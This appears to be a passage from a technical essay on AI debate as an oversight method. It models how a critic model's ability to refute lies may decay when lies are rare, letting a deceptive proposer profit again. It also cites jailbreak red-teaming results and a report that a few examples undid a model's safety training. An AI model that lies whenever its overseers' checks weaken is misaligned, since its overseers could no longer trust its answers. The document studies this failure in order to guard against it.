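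Models of cooperation show a related pattern. In *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*, a strategy that copies its partner's last move can spread among players who never cooperate. Unconditional cooperators can then replace it because they avoid the long runs of retaliation that follow a single mistake. Once everyone cooperates unconditionally, defectors quickly take over.

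The debate table is an illustration, not a forecast. It contains only one lie, treats refutation as all or nothing, and assumes a value for $c$ that no one has measured. It also gives an equilibrium without showing that training would reach it.

### Does refutation come free with reasoning?

A natural objection is that a strong reasoner can refute lies anyway, so the skill takes no extra resources. Irving and colleagues made a similar argument when they asked whether debate would make models weaker. They argued that looking for counterarguments is a good way to think, and that strong models might challenge their own reasoning even without being trained to. In the running example, an honest proposer has to treat $x = 2$ as a separate case to get the right answer, and the critic uses the same fact to expose the bad division.

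In the three-strategy model, however, nothing prevents drift when the cost $c$ is zero. The objection works only if the ability to refute lies also helps in honest debates, which makes $c$ negative. A debater with the refutation then always does better than one without it, so in the only equilibrium every debater is honest and keeps the refutation. Even a tiny benefit is enough in the model, though in real training it would also have to outweigh random drift.

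Being able to refute lies that resemble honest mistakes probably brings such a benefit while those mistakes last, but the argument is weaker for other lies. The critic must also get the judge to accept the flaws it finds. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that debate helped only under two conditions: the critic had to classify answers more accurately than a judge who saw only the proposer's opening, and the judge had to check the critic's claims instead of summarising them. The gap between a model's ability to produce answers and its ability to verify them did not predict when debate would help. *Learning from Self-Debate* treats critique as a separate training target alongside problem solving, which suggests that its designers did not expect critique to develop from problem solving alone. Neither paper measures whether the ability to refute lies survives a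 long period of honesty.

A protocol could instead make refutation depend less on recognising a particular lie. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which Alice, the proposer, divides her claim into smaller claims and Bob, the critic, uses a fixed random rule to pick one to examine. Suppose a claim is true if most published papers support it, and Alice says that two thirds do. If the claim is false, at most half do, so she has misreported at least a sixth of all the papers, which is a quarter of those she counts as support. Bob therefore has at least a 25% chance of finding a false statement if he picks one of those papers at random, even if he doesn't know in advance which ones she misreported.

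Following this rule is a dominant strategy for Bob, meaning that no other strategy does better, whatever Alice does. Prover-estimator debate has a weaker guarantee. Every dishonest strategy can be beaten, but different ones may require different replies. Li and colleagues expect dominant strategies to make training more stable.

The method works best when no single piece of evidence is decisive. It works poorly on a proof with 50 essential steps, because one false step ruins the proof and a random pick finds that step only 2% of the time. The critic in the running example would still need to recognise the bad division. Following the rule is also only weakly dominant for Bob. An honest Alice wins whatever he does, so a trained Bob gets no reward for continuing to follow the rule and can still drift away from it. If ordinary code did the sampling instead, further training could not erode that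 part of the refutation.

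## Whether an unused refutation skill decays

For the cycle to continue once lies are rare, the critic has to get worse at refuting them. A skill decays when training on something else changes the weights it uses. Lack of practice alone cannot cause this, because weights do not change without training. A checkpoint saved ten years ago would refute the bad division as well today as it did then. Debate training keeps changing the weights after lies become rare, so whether the critic gets worse at refuting them depends on the direction of those changes.

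### How other training erodes a skill

Let $L_r$ be the refutation loss, a number that is low when the critic reliably exposes the bad division. Its gradient $g_r$ lists how fast that loss rises as each weight rises. Let $g_o$ be the corresponding gradient for the debates that the model is actually having. A training step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weights by $-\eta g_o$, so for a small step

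$$\Delta L_r \approx -\eta\, g_r \cdot g_o.$$

The dot product multiplies matching entries of the two lists and adds up the results. If it is positive, the current debates improve the refutation skill without any practice at it. If it is zero, the step doesn't change the skill. Only a negative dot product, where the gradients conflict, raises the loss. *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) uses the same expansion and calls the negative case interference and the positive case synergy.

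Two weights are enough for an example. Suppose $a$ governs how readily the critic tests special values such as $x = 2$, and $b$ how readily it quotes the exact line it objects to. Refuting the bad division takes both, so let the refutation skill be

$$q = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a+b)}}, \qquad L_r = -\ln q.$$

With $a = 1.2$ and $b = 1.0$, the skill is 90%, and both entries of $g_r$ are $-(1-q)$, or about −0.1. Now the critic faces only honest proofs, and complaints about notation win it the most reward. These complaints leave less room for testing special values but benefit from exact quotation, so let $g_o = (0.5, -0.2)$. Then

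$$g_r \cdot g_o = (-0.1)(0.5) + (-0.1)(-0.2) = -0.03.$$

At a learning rate of 0.1, one step raises the refutation loss by 0.003 and lowers the skill from 90.0% to 89.8%. If every later step moved the weights in the same way, the skill would be about 79% after 30 steps and 60% after 60. After 87 steps it would drop below 40%, the level below which lying becomes advantageous in the running example.

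If the critic instead practised on honest mistakes that it could expose by testing special values, $g_o$ might be $(-0.3, -0.1)$. The dot product would be +0.04, and the critic would get better at refuting the bad division without encountering it. Whether practising on honest mistakes preserves the critic's ability to refute a lie therefore depends on the sign of the dot product, which could differ between lies.

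A critic that has fully mastered a refutation has a gradient $g_r$ close to zero, so the first-order term nearly vanishes. The remaining term is smaller, grows with the square of the step, and cannot be negative at a minimum of the loss. The first conflicting updates therefore do little harm, and a test soon after the lies disappear could make the skill look more durable than it is.

In language models, new training often seems to conflict with old knowledge. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) compared gradients parameter by parameter and found that changes to 50–75% of parameters during new training worked against old knowledge. Changes to the rest helped preserve it, but generally not enough to outweigh the harm. *Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks* (2026) used a much simpler system and varied how far a second task contradicted the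 first. Forgetting was worst when the two tasks required opposite outputs for the same inputs, and much milder when the second task was a compromise.

The first-order formula is much more accurate for one step than for a whole training run. Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, tested a first-order model on language models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. For small changes to the weights, its predictions correlated with the measured effects at 0.974 to 0.998. But five preregistered predictions of forgetting failed. In the smallest model, forgetting one fact took a change about 18 times larger than any they had validated the method on. The 87 steps in the example depend on the same weak assumption, that the gradients of the other debates stay as they were at the start.

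### What happens when language models learn something new

A network can lose a learned skill when later training on other data changes the weights that skill used. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this problem in small networks that learned one thing after another, and called it catastrophic interference. Most researchers now call it catastrophic forgetting. Recent experiments with language models mostly compare later training by supervised fine-tuning, which makes a model imitate supplied answers, with later training by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own attempts.

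In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) used reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and software tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. For reinforcement learning they used GRPO, a policy-gradient method that compares several attempts at the same question, with a reward for success and no KL penalty. They trained dozens of models with different settings and tested the language models on unrelated benchmarks, such as general knowledge and programming. When the two methods reached the same level of success on the new task, models trained with reinforcement learning kept their old abilities almost unchanged, while those trained with supervised fine-tuning lost much of them.

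Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same pattern in Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on one task and measured the average drop on the others, including mathematics and safety. For the two larger models, the gains on the new task and the drops elsewhere, in percentage points, were:

| Training task | Method | Llama 3.1 8B: gain / drop | Qwen 2.5 7B: gain / drop |
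|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | Supervised | 25.2 / 27.8 | 24.2 / 5.6 |
| | GRPO | 18.4 / 3.4 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| General knowledge | Supervised | 11.1 / 38.5 | 9.4 / 14.6 |
| | GRPO | 14.6 / −0.2 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | Supervised | 25.5 / 36.4 | 10.4 / 29.2 |
| | GRPO | 60.4 / −0.5 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

A negative drop is a small improvement. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) likewise reports that models trained with on-policy methods kept abilities that the training did not cover.

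Both groups credit on-policy data for reducing forgetting. An on-policy method samples answers the model already gives with some probability and makes the better ones more likely. Supervised fine-tuning can pull the model towards answers it would almost never have given. To separate this from the effect of learning from failures, Shenfeld and colleagues compared two on-policy methods with two that were not. One method in each pair also used wrong answers. Only on-policy sampling made a difference. Chen and colleagues removed the KL penalty and saw little change, except in Llama models learning to follow instructions. They also reduced forgetting under supervised fine-tuning by having the model generate fresh training answers at the start of each pass through the data.

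The two groups disagree about how well a single measure predicts forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues propose the KL divergence between the original and trained models on the new task. A curve based on it accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% in language models. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting, and some supervised runs had higher divergence but showed less forgetting.

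These results count against any simple claim that a debate critic must forget what it stops practising. But they come from training on a single task, and forgetting looks worse over longer sequences of tasks. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model on five reasoning tasks in turn. With GRPO, the model averaged 59.34% accuracy when tested on each task right after training on it, but 48.46% across the same tasks at the end. With GSPO, a related method, the average fell from 70.07% to 55.93%. The researchers suspect that earlier studies found less forgetting partly because they used old or narrow benchmarks.

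### Why on-policy training may not protect the refutation

In on-policy training, the critic trains on its own responses, but those are responses to whatever the proposer argues. If the proposer stops using the lie that depends on dividing by $x - 2$, the critic can train for another million debates without ever responding to it.

A critic that stays close to the old model on its training debates can still drift from it on others. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, policy gradients with a pass-or-fail reward converge to the successful policy closest in KL to the starting one. In debate training, that closeness is measured only on the debates the model has. If a model stored its response to each input separately, training on honest proofs would leave its responses to false ones unchanged. In a real network the responses share weights, so training that changes the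 critic little on honest proofs can change it much more on false ones.

Luo and colleagues make this objection in general form, with a bound on how much performance on an old task can change. Applied to refutation skill, which is a probability, it becomes

$$|q_{\text{old}} - q_{\text{new}}| \le \sqrt{\frac{T}{2}\,\bar{K}},$$

where $T$ is the maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the critic's reply, and $\bar{K}$ is the average KL divergence per token between the old critic and the new one. With $T = 200$ and $\bar{K} = 0.0001$, the skill can change by at most 10 percentage points. But $\bar{K}$ has to come from debates that contain the lie. A KL penalty computed on honest debates controls a different quantity, and the two are close only if honest and dishonest debates are similar enough. In the experiment on five tasks, a penalty of the usual kind held back new learning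 without reliably improving retention across model sizes.

A theoretical result that seems to favour on-policy training depends on a similar condition. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) models a system with one old behaviour and one new behaviour. Imitating only new examples drives the probability of the old behaviour to zero. An on-policy objective preserves the old behaviour, but the model assumes a target that explicitly includes it. Rewards from honest debates provide no such target for refuting lies. The paper also describes "old-mode starvation", in which batches happen to contain no examples of the old behaviour and training proceeds as if only the new one mattered. In the earlier example, a lie turns up once every 20 steps, so 95% of steps contain none.

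The benchmarks also cover quite different tasks, such as knowing history and solving arithmetic puzzles. Refuting a bad division and complaining about notation are both ways to criticise a proof, so training that rewards one seems more likely to displace the other. It could also help the other if both rely on close reading. We can't tell from experiments on unrelated benchmarks which effect is larger.

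### Lost or merely unelicited

A critic that stops refuting a lie may still have the ability to refute it. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, designed an experiment to distinguish lost knowledge from knowledge a model retains but fails to use. They trained a new model on invented biographies of 100,000 people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then taught it about 20,000 others. Within 150 training steps, accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

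At each checkpoint they retrained a copy of the model on questions about half of the original people and tested it on the other half. The retraining could restore the model's ability to answer such questions, but it could not supply the facts about the held-out half. Accuracy on that half returned to nearly 100% for copies taken early in the new training and to 96% for those taken at the end. The model had therefore kept most of the knowledge, though it was no longer using it to answer the questions.

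Something similar happened to safety training. Ten examples designed to undo it lowered a Llama 2 chat model's rate of resisting harmful requests from 100% to 0%, and ten examples of refusals restored it to about 99%.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, explain how a model can stop recalling facts and later recall them again. They also used invented biographies, but drew the new answers from only part of the range of possible answers. At first, training shifts the model's internal representations of all facts in one shared direction, towards the new answers. The old facts keep their positions relative to each other, but the model now favours the new answers. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, the shared shift starts to hurt performance, and training partly reverses it. Recall of the old facts then recovers, although the model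 never sees them again. Meanwhile, smaller changes specific to each fact accumulate and slowly cause permanent forgetting.

In OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained model with a billion parameters, recall recovered in this way when the new facts were arbitrary, such as random employers for invented people. It did not recover when the new facts had a pattern, such as when the kind of product partly predicted the kind of manufacturer. In that case, the shared shift kept helping with the new facts, so training never reversed it. When Palit and colleagues removed a single direction from the update to each weight matrix, the model could again recall most of the old facts.

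Honest debates look more like the second case because they have a strong pattern, in which the proof is usually sound and the critic does best with a minor complaint. If refutation skill behaves like factual recall, a shared shift towards minor complaints could hide many refutations at once and last as long as the proposer stays honest. This extrapolates from facts to arguments and relies on one small model.

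A hidden refutation doesn't deter lying any better than a lost one. The proposer's reward depends on what the critic does in the debate, so lying pays in both cases once $q$ falls below the threshold. The difference is in how long the lie keeps winning. In experiments on himself, published in 1885, the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus measured memory by how much faster he relearned material he had learned before. The same measure, known as savings, works here:

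$$\text{savings} = 1 - \frac{\text{examples needed to relearn}}{\text{examples needed the first time}}.$$

If a critic first needed 2,000 encounters with the bad division to improve from 30% to 90% and now needs 100 to do so again, the savings are 95%, and most of the skill was probably still there. Savings near zero suggest that training overwrote the skill.

Relearning speed alone can mislead, because a model that has become a better reasoner may learn any refutation faster. A fair test would also measure how quickly the same critic learns to refute an equally difficult lie for the first time. It could also borrow the held-out design of Zheng and colleagues, retraining the critic on proofs that cancel $x - 2$ and testing it on proofs that cancel $\sin x$. A check that takes even less compute is to tell the critic to examine every cancelled factor. If it then exposes the lie at once, it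 still had the skill and had only stopped checking those factors.

Spare capacity probably affects which kind of forgetting occurs. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, found that small models trained close to saturation could not absorb new material without overwriting old knowledge. When models had spare capacity, low learning rates reduced forgetting but required many more steps. In a large debate model with plenty of capacity, refutations may therefore be suppressed more often than erased.

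### Does the liar forget too?

If a critic forgets refutations it no longer uses, a proposer should also forget lies it no longer tells. A proposer that has forgotten how to deceive cannot exploit the critic's lost ability to catch lies.

There is some evidence for this from safety training, where one model attacks and another defends. In Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, an attacker rewrites harmful requests so that a defender will answer them, while the defender learns to refuse. The two are separate models that take turns training with GRPO. Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *DACE*, later tested MAGIC's attacker on 600 harmful requests against four models it had not trained against. Its success rates were:

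| Target model | Untrained attacker | Step 150 | Step 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.67% | 29.50% | 6.67% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37.33% | 54.50% | 25.83% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.00% | 33.17% | 13.33% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.83% | 58.33% | 11.50% |
| Average | 33.46% | 43.88% | 14.33% |

After 300 steps, the attacker did worse against every target than a model never trained to attack. None of these targets had trained against the attacker, so stronger defenders cannot explain the decline. The attacker itself had become less capable, at least in the attacks it produced.

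This decline is suggestive, but it isn't a clean case of forgetting through disuse, because MAGIC's attacker never stopped attacking. Yu and colleagues attribute the decline to a collapse onto a few kinds of attack, and their own attacker, which earned a bonus for variety, kept improving. They did not retrain MAGIC's attacker to see how quickly it recovered, so the missing skill may only be hidden. They also say it peaked at 47.33%, but that figure comes from a version without the initial supervised training, so the decline should be measured from 43.88%.

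Attacks can become less varied without becoming less effective. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter attacker against a smaller defender in three runs. The attacks lost 37% to 39% of their variety, but their success rate against a frozen copy of the original defender rose by 58 to 81 percentage points.

One difference between the two experiments is how often the attacker succeeded. In the experiment by Tava, the attacker's success rate rose from about 4% to 40% during training. By step 300, MAGIC's attacker succeeded against MAGIC's own defender less than 4% of the time. GRPO learns from differences between attempts at the same request, so when every attempt fails equally, the success reward provides no training signal. Other rewards, such as MAGIC's reward for correct formatting, can still change the weights. The success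 reward would then do little to reinforce an attack skill that almost never wins, much like a refutation that the critic never needs. The systems differ in many other ways, so this explanation remains a conjecture.

A proposer in debate can stop lying more easily than it can lose the ability to lie. Training directly lowers the probability of lying because lies lose debates, and this can leave the ability intact. In the Llama 2 experiment, ten examples were enough to undo extensive safety training, which suggests that a suppressed behaviour may take little training to bring back.

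The skill a lie requires also matters. Dividing by $x - 2$ is a slip any student could make, and inventing a quotation takes no more ability than writing a plausible sentence, so a proposer is unlikely to forget either. The objection is strongest for elaborate lies, such as a false proof with an error hidden across 30 pages, because constructing one takes skill that could decay through disuse. It is weakest for lies that are easy to produce but that only a careful critic can catch.

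When one model plays both roles, solving problems honestly probably exercises some of the knowledge the critic needs, but sharing weights can also do harm. Wen and colleagues gave their attacker and defender separate weights because they expected opposing goals to produce conflicting gradients in a single network.

### Which side relearns first

Once a lie starts to win, the proposer learns to tell it more often, and the critic gets practice refuting it in the same debates. How common the lie becomes depends on how many of those debates the critic needs before it can refute the lie.

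Suppose a lie starts at one debate in 10,000 and, with the critic at 30%, beats honesty by 0.1 in average reward. Under the multiplicative updates described earlier, with the same step size ($k = 0.2$) and 512 debates per step, the lie's frequency by the time the critic has met it $n$ times is approximately

$$p \approx 1 - e^{-0.02n/512},$$

plus the small starting frequency. A critic that has only to recover a hidden refutation might need ten encounters, by which time the lie appears in about 0.05% of debates. If it needs 1,000, the figure is about 4%, and at 10,000 it is about 32%. The estimate assumes that the critic stays at 30% until it has had enough practice and then recovers at once, so it overstates the lie's advantage when recovery is gradual.

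Under the plain policy gradient, by contrast, the lie spreads so slowly that its frequency rises by only about 4% of its starting value while the critic meets it 1,000 times. But those encounters take almost 20,000 steps, and the critic has to retain what it learns between them. In the two-weight example, conflicting updates subtract 0.03 from $a + b$ at each step. With one encounter every 20 steps, each encounter would have to add 0.6 to keep the skill from declining. The critic might therefore never relearn the refutation while the lie is this rare.

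The proposer also has an advantage that doesn't depend on speed, because it needs only one lie that still works, while the critic has to be able to refute all of them. Suppose there are 200 possible lies and, after a long honest period, each has a 5% chance of being one that the proposer can still tell and the critic can no longer refute. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one such lie exists is more than 99.99%. The true probability is lower because related lies share refutations, so the chances are not independent. Even so, a critic that can still refute most lies could be vulnerable.

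## Strategy cycling and how it differs from forgetting

In strategy cycling, training keeps returning to strategies it had abandoned instead of settling. For example, a lie that the critic had learned to refute may start winning again, then lose once the critic relearns the refutation. Forgetting can cause cycling, but so can the game's payoffs or the players' learning rule, even when a player has perfect memory.

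Researchers often don't distinguish between these causes. In a post about its StarCraft program, DeepMind (2019) called forgetting the most salient drawback of self-play and illustrated it with an agent that moves from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, likewise links cycling in self-play to agents forgetting how to beat their earlier versions. But a player can cycle this way without forgetting anything. It may still know how to play paper but choose scissors because scissors beats its opponent's current strategy. More practice wouldn't help this player, though it would help a critic that had forgotten a refutation.

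### Three causes

In rock-paper-scissors every option loses to another, so a player that always switches to whatever beats its current opponent never stops switching. The same could happen in debate if the judge's preferences were circular. For example, a judge might find detailed arguments more convincing than blunt ones, blunt ones more convincing than emotional ones, and emotional ones more convincing than detailed ones. Debaters trained on that judge could cycle through the three styles indefinitely without getting any better.

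A circular game still has an equilibrium, in which each player mixes its options at random. Whether training settles there depends on the learning rule. Suppose a proposer hides an error in one half of a proof, and the critic has room to check only one half and wins if it picks the right one. At equilibrium both choose each half equally often. Let $x$ be the probability that the proposer hides the error in the first half, and $y$ the probability that the critic checks that half. With +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, multiplicative updates give

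$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 2k\,x(1-x)(1-2y), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = 2k\,y(1-y)(2x-1).$$

Under these equations the product $x(1-x)\,y(1-y)$ never changes. It equals 0.0625 at the equilibrium. If the proposer starts by using the first half 90% of the time while the critic chooses evenly, the product stays at 0.0225, so the two players circle the equilibrium forever without getting closer.

*Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) covers a broad family of learning rules that includes multiplicative updates. It proves that in a zero-sum game with an equilibrium that uses every strategy, almost every path of play returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. The proof treats learning as a continuous flow, but real training moves in separate steps. *Disc Game Dynamics* (Lechon-Alonso, Dennehy and colleagues, 2025) notes that with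 separate steps, the replicator dynamics move away from such an equilibrium instead of orbiting it.

Forgetting can happen without a circular game or an awkward learning rule. Training can find a best strategy, such as being honest and able to refute every lie, and later lose it even though no reward favoured losing it.

### How much of a game is circular

Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, give a way to measure the circular part of a game. Let $\phi(i,j)$ be the probability that player $i$ beats player $j$, minus one half. Their framework covers only symmetric games, in which both players have the same role. One-sided debate fits if each pair of checkpoints plays in both roles. With $w(p_i, c_j)$ for the probability that the judge sides with the proposer from checkpoint $i$ against the critic from checkpoint $j$,

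$$\phi(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[w(p_i,c_j) - w(p_j,c_i)\right].$$

A game is transitive if each player has a rating $f$ and every result is a difference in ratings, $\phi(i,j) = f(i) - f(j)$. It is cyclic if every player's average score against the whole population is zero. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that every game of this kind is the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic one. In the transitive part, each player's rating is its average score in the original game. The cyclic part is what remains after subtracting the rating differences from the original results.

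The three-strategy model from earlier makes a good test case. Take its strategies in the same order (honest with the refutation, honest without it, lying), and suppose that keeping the refutation costs nothing. The average scores are 1/3, −1/3 and 0, and the payoffs split as follows:

$$\begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 & 0 \end{bmatrix} = \underbrace{\begin{bmatrix} 0 & \tfrac23 & \tfrac13 \\ -\tfrac23 & 0 & -\tfrac13 \\ -\tfrac13 & \tfrac13 & 0 \end{bmatrix}}_{\text{transitive}} + \underbrace{\begin{bmatrix} 0 & -\tfrac23 & \tfrac23 \\ \tfrac23 & 0 & -\tfrac23 \\ -\tfrac23 & \tfrac23 & 0 \end{bmatrix}}_{\text{cyclic}}$$

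The cyclic part is rock-paper-scissors, but in the full game a debater with the refutation never loses. A game can therefore have a large cyclic part and still have a best strategy. The split also depends on the population, since adding more liars would change every debater's average.

If keeping the refutation reduces a debater's payoff even slightly, the honest debater without it narrowly beats the honest debater with it, and every strategy then loses to some other strategy. Training would be rewarding the honest debater for dropping the refutation. This would look just like forgetting in the transcripts, but the payoffs would be the cause.

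Self-play assumes that the game is mostly transitive. Balduzzi and colleagues describe this as assuming that a model that beats its latest version also beats all the earlier ones. According to *A-PSRO* (2023), real games typically have both transitive and cyclic parts, and gradient-based training often stalls in the cyclic part. The paper borrows the image of a spinning top to describe this structure, with strength increasing up the axis and cycles running around it.

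### Telling forgetting from a circular game

Developers can use saved checkpoints to tell these cases apart. When a lie returns, they can give the same false proof to critics from earlier in training. If an old critic exposes the lie and the current one does not, the current one has lost something. This doesn't establish forgetting, because in rock-paper-scissors an old paper player also beats a player that has returned to rock. Developers also need to look for a strategy that beats the old checkpoint. Every checkpoint has such a counter in a truly circular game, but in a forgetting cycle nothing beats the checkpoint with the intact refutation.

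The table below shows the pattern with invented win rates, counting a tie as half a win.

| Saved checkpoint | Result against the returned strategy | Worst result against any checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| *Forgetting cycle (a lie returns)* | | |
| Early liar | 50% | 10% |
| Honest, refutation intact | 90% | 50% |
| Honest, refutation faded | 30% | 30% |
| *Rock-paper-scissors (rock returns)* | | |
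| Rock | 50% | 0% |
| Paper | 100% | 0% |
| Scissors | 0% | 0% |

Failing to find a counter among the saved checkpoints is weaker evidence than finding one. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that a player that looks beaten may belong to a cycle that nobody has fully observed. For example, someone who had seen only rock and paper would conclude that paper is simply better. Developers would therefore also have to freeze the old checkpoint and train new opponents against it, and the result is only as reliable as that training is thorough.

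An old critic can also fail the test even when forgetting has occurred. The returning proposer may have changed the lie, for instance by inventing a quotation from a different textbook, so that it now defeats critics that could refute the original. Whole-game win rates can also mislead, because an early checkpoint may lose debates simply because it is worse at mathematics. Comparing critics on identical false proofs is safer.

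The test doesn't distinguish cycling caused by circular payoffs from cycling caused by a learning rule that circles an equilibrium. In the example with two halves of a proof, a critic that checks the first half 90% of the time loses to a proposer that hides its errors in the second half, so nearly every checkpoint has a counter in that example too. To tell the two causes apart, developers would have to retrain with a different learning rule and see whether the cycling stops.

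### A model of lying and refutation skill

A model with two equations is enough to show a cycle caused by forgetting alone. Let $p$ be the lie's frequency and $q$ the critic's refutation skill. Suppose that honest answers win half of their debates, so that lying beats honesty by $1 - 2q$ when a win is worth 1 and a loss −1. (The threshold is then 0.5, not the 0.4 of the running example.) The proposer learns by multiplicative updates:

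$$\frac{dp}{dt} = a\,p(1-p)(1-2q), \qquad \frac{dq}{dt} = b\,p(1-q) - d\,q.$$

Here $a$ sets how fast the proposer learns, and $b$ sets how much the critic gains from practice. The critic practises only when the proposer lies, so the practice term includes $p$. The last term represents forgetting at rate $d$. Without it, the critic's skill could never fall, and once that skill passed 0.5, the lie would disappear permanently.

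Both rates of change are zero at

$$q = \frac{1}{2}, \qquad p = \frac{d}{b}.$$

At this rest point, with $b = 1$ and $d = 0.01$, the proposer lies in 1% of debates, which gives the critic just enough practice to offset its forgetting. The proposer would lie more often if the critic forgot faster or learned more slowly.

Training reaches the rest point through damped swings. Close to it, the equations are nearly linear, and their solutions behave like $e^{\lambda t}$ with

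$$\lambda = -d \pm \sqrt{d^2 - a\,d\left(1 - \frac{d}{b}\right)}.$$

The system oscillates when $a(1 - d/b)$ is greater than $d$, because the square root is then imaginary. With $a = 0.5$, each small swing takes about 90 steps and is about 60% smaller than the one before. Slower forgetting makes the swings less frequent but more persistent. At $d = 0.0001$, each swing takes almost 900 steps and is less than 10% smaller than the one before.

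Debate training would not normally start near the rest point. Suppose that it has just suppressed a lie, so that the lie is down to 1% of debates and the critic catches it 90% of the time. While the lie is rare, the critic gets almost no practice, so ignore that term for the moment. The skill then decays as $q = 0.9\,e^{-0.01t}$, and the log-odds of lying change by

$$0.5\left[t - 180\left(1 - e^{-0.01t}\right)\right].$$

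The skill falls below 0.5 when $t = 100\ln 1.8$, or after about 59 steps. By then the log-odds have fallen by 10.6, and the proposer tells the lie in about one in four million debates. From that point lying is to the proposer's advantage. The bracket returns to zero after about 132 steps, when the proposer again tells the lie in 1% of debates and the skill is down to 0.24.

Solving the full equations numerically changes this first swing only a little. The lie returns to 1% about a step later, with the skill nearer 0.27 because the critic has already had some practice. In the same solution, the lie then peaks at about 6% of debates around step 146. The skill recovers to about 0.63, well short of the original 0.9, and the lie's next low point is about one debate in 700.

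These swings depend heavily on the learning rule. Under the plain policy gradient, which replaces $p(1-p)$ with its square, the same constants produce almost no swing. The lie's frequency drops from 1% to just under 0.9%, and the critic's skill falls to about 0.5 and stays near there. The proposer never gets rid of the lie, so the critic keeps getting regular practice.

### What finite sampling changes

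The equations adjust $p$ at every step, even if no debater tells the lie, but real training can reinforce a lie only after it appears in a debate. If the lie appeared in one debate in four million and each step had 512 debates, it would turn up about once in 7,800 steps, so it could not start to recover at step 59 merely because it had become advantageous.

Sampling also slows the lie's decline, because a lie that nobody tells cannot lose. Its probability may therefore get stuck well above one in four million. Suppose it is stuck at one in 100,000 when the skill passes 0.5. The average wait for the next lie is about 195 steps, and by then the skill has fallen to about 0.07. The wait is longer and the critic loses more skill than in the simple calculation, so the returning lie beats honesty by 0.86, compared with 0.52 at step 132 in that calculation. A lie stuck at one in 10,000 would turn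 up within about 20 steps, and the relapse would come slightly sooner than the equations predict.

Chance can also sustain swings that would otherwise die out. Galla (2011), in *Cycles of cooperation and defection in imperfect learning*, studied two players who give less weight to older experience and observe a batch of their opponent's moves before each update. The players spiralled into a fixed point when the batches were very large, but kept swinging when each batch had ten moves. Random sampling errors kept pushing them away from the fixed point, and they swung on their way back. The size of the swings was inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size, so quadrupling the batch size would halve them.

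The debate model also spirals into its rest point, so the same mechanism should apply. At the rest point, a step of 512 debates contains about five lies on average, and chance typically moves that number by about two in either direction.

### Retaliators, cooperators and defectors

The closest worked example is the cycle of cooperation and defection mentioned earlier, which arises in the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. In a single round, a player always scores higher by defecting, but both score higher if they both cooperate than if they both defect. When the same players meet repeatedly, a player can punish defection by copying the partner's last move, a strategy called tit-for-tat.

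*Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection* (Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak, 2005) found that finite populations in a model cycled from defectors to tit-for-tat players, then to unconditional cooperators, and back to defectors.

Toupo, Rand and Strogatz (2015), in *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, explain each move. With their payoffs, and with no cost to retaliating, the strategies earn the following per round over a long series of meetings:

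| Payoff to the row strategy | Against defector | Against retaliator | Against cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defector | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Retaliator | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Cooperator | 0 | 3 | 3 |

When there are no defectors, retaliators and cooperators both earn 3, so selection doesn't favour either and their shares can drift. Suppose a fraction $y$ of the population retaliates and the rest cooperate unconditionally. A newly arrived defector earns

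$$y + 5(1-y) = 5 - 4y,$$

which is more than 3 when $y$ is below one half. By coincidence, this is the same threshold as in the three-strategy debate model.

If retaliating slightly lowers a player's payoff, for instance because the player has to keep track of its partner's moves, selection replaces retaliators with unconditional cooperators. In the model by Toupo and colleagues, defectors then take over and stay. Adding mutation can keep the population cycling instead. In one version, a fixed proportion of retaliators' offspring become unconditional cooperators, regardless of which strategy has the higher payoff. This resembles the forgetting term in the debate model, because the threat weakens without any reward for weakening it. Depending on the mutation rate and how much retaliating lowers the payoff, the population either settles into a permanent cycle or is taken over by defectors.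 Mutation between any other two strategies, in either direction, can also produce permanent cycles.

The analogy with debate has limits. Defection in the prisoner's dilemma is hard to dislodge because a lone retaliator among defectors gains nothing. A critic that can refute a common lie starts winning at once, so debate should recover faster in that respect. But a single mutation can create a complete retaliator, while a critic that has truly lost a refutation has to relearn it over many debates.

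### Why a good average does not make the last checkpoint safe

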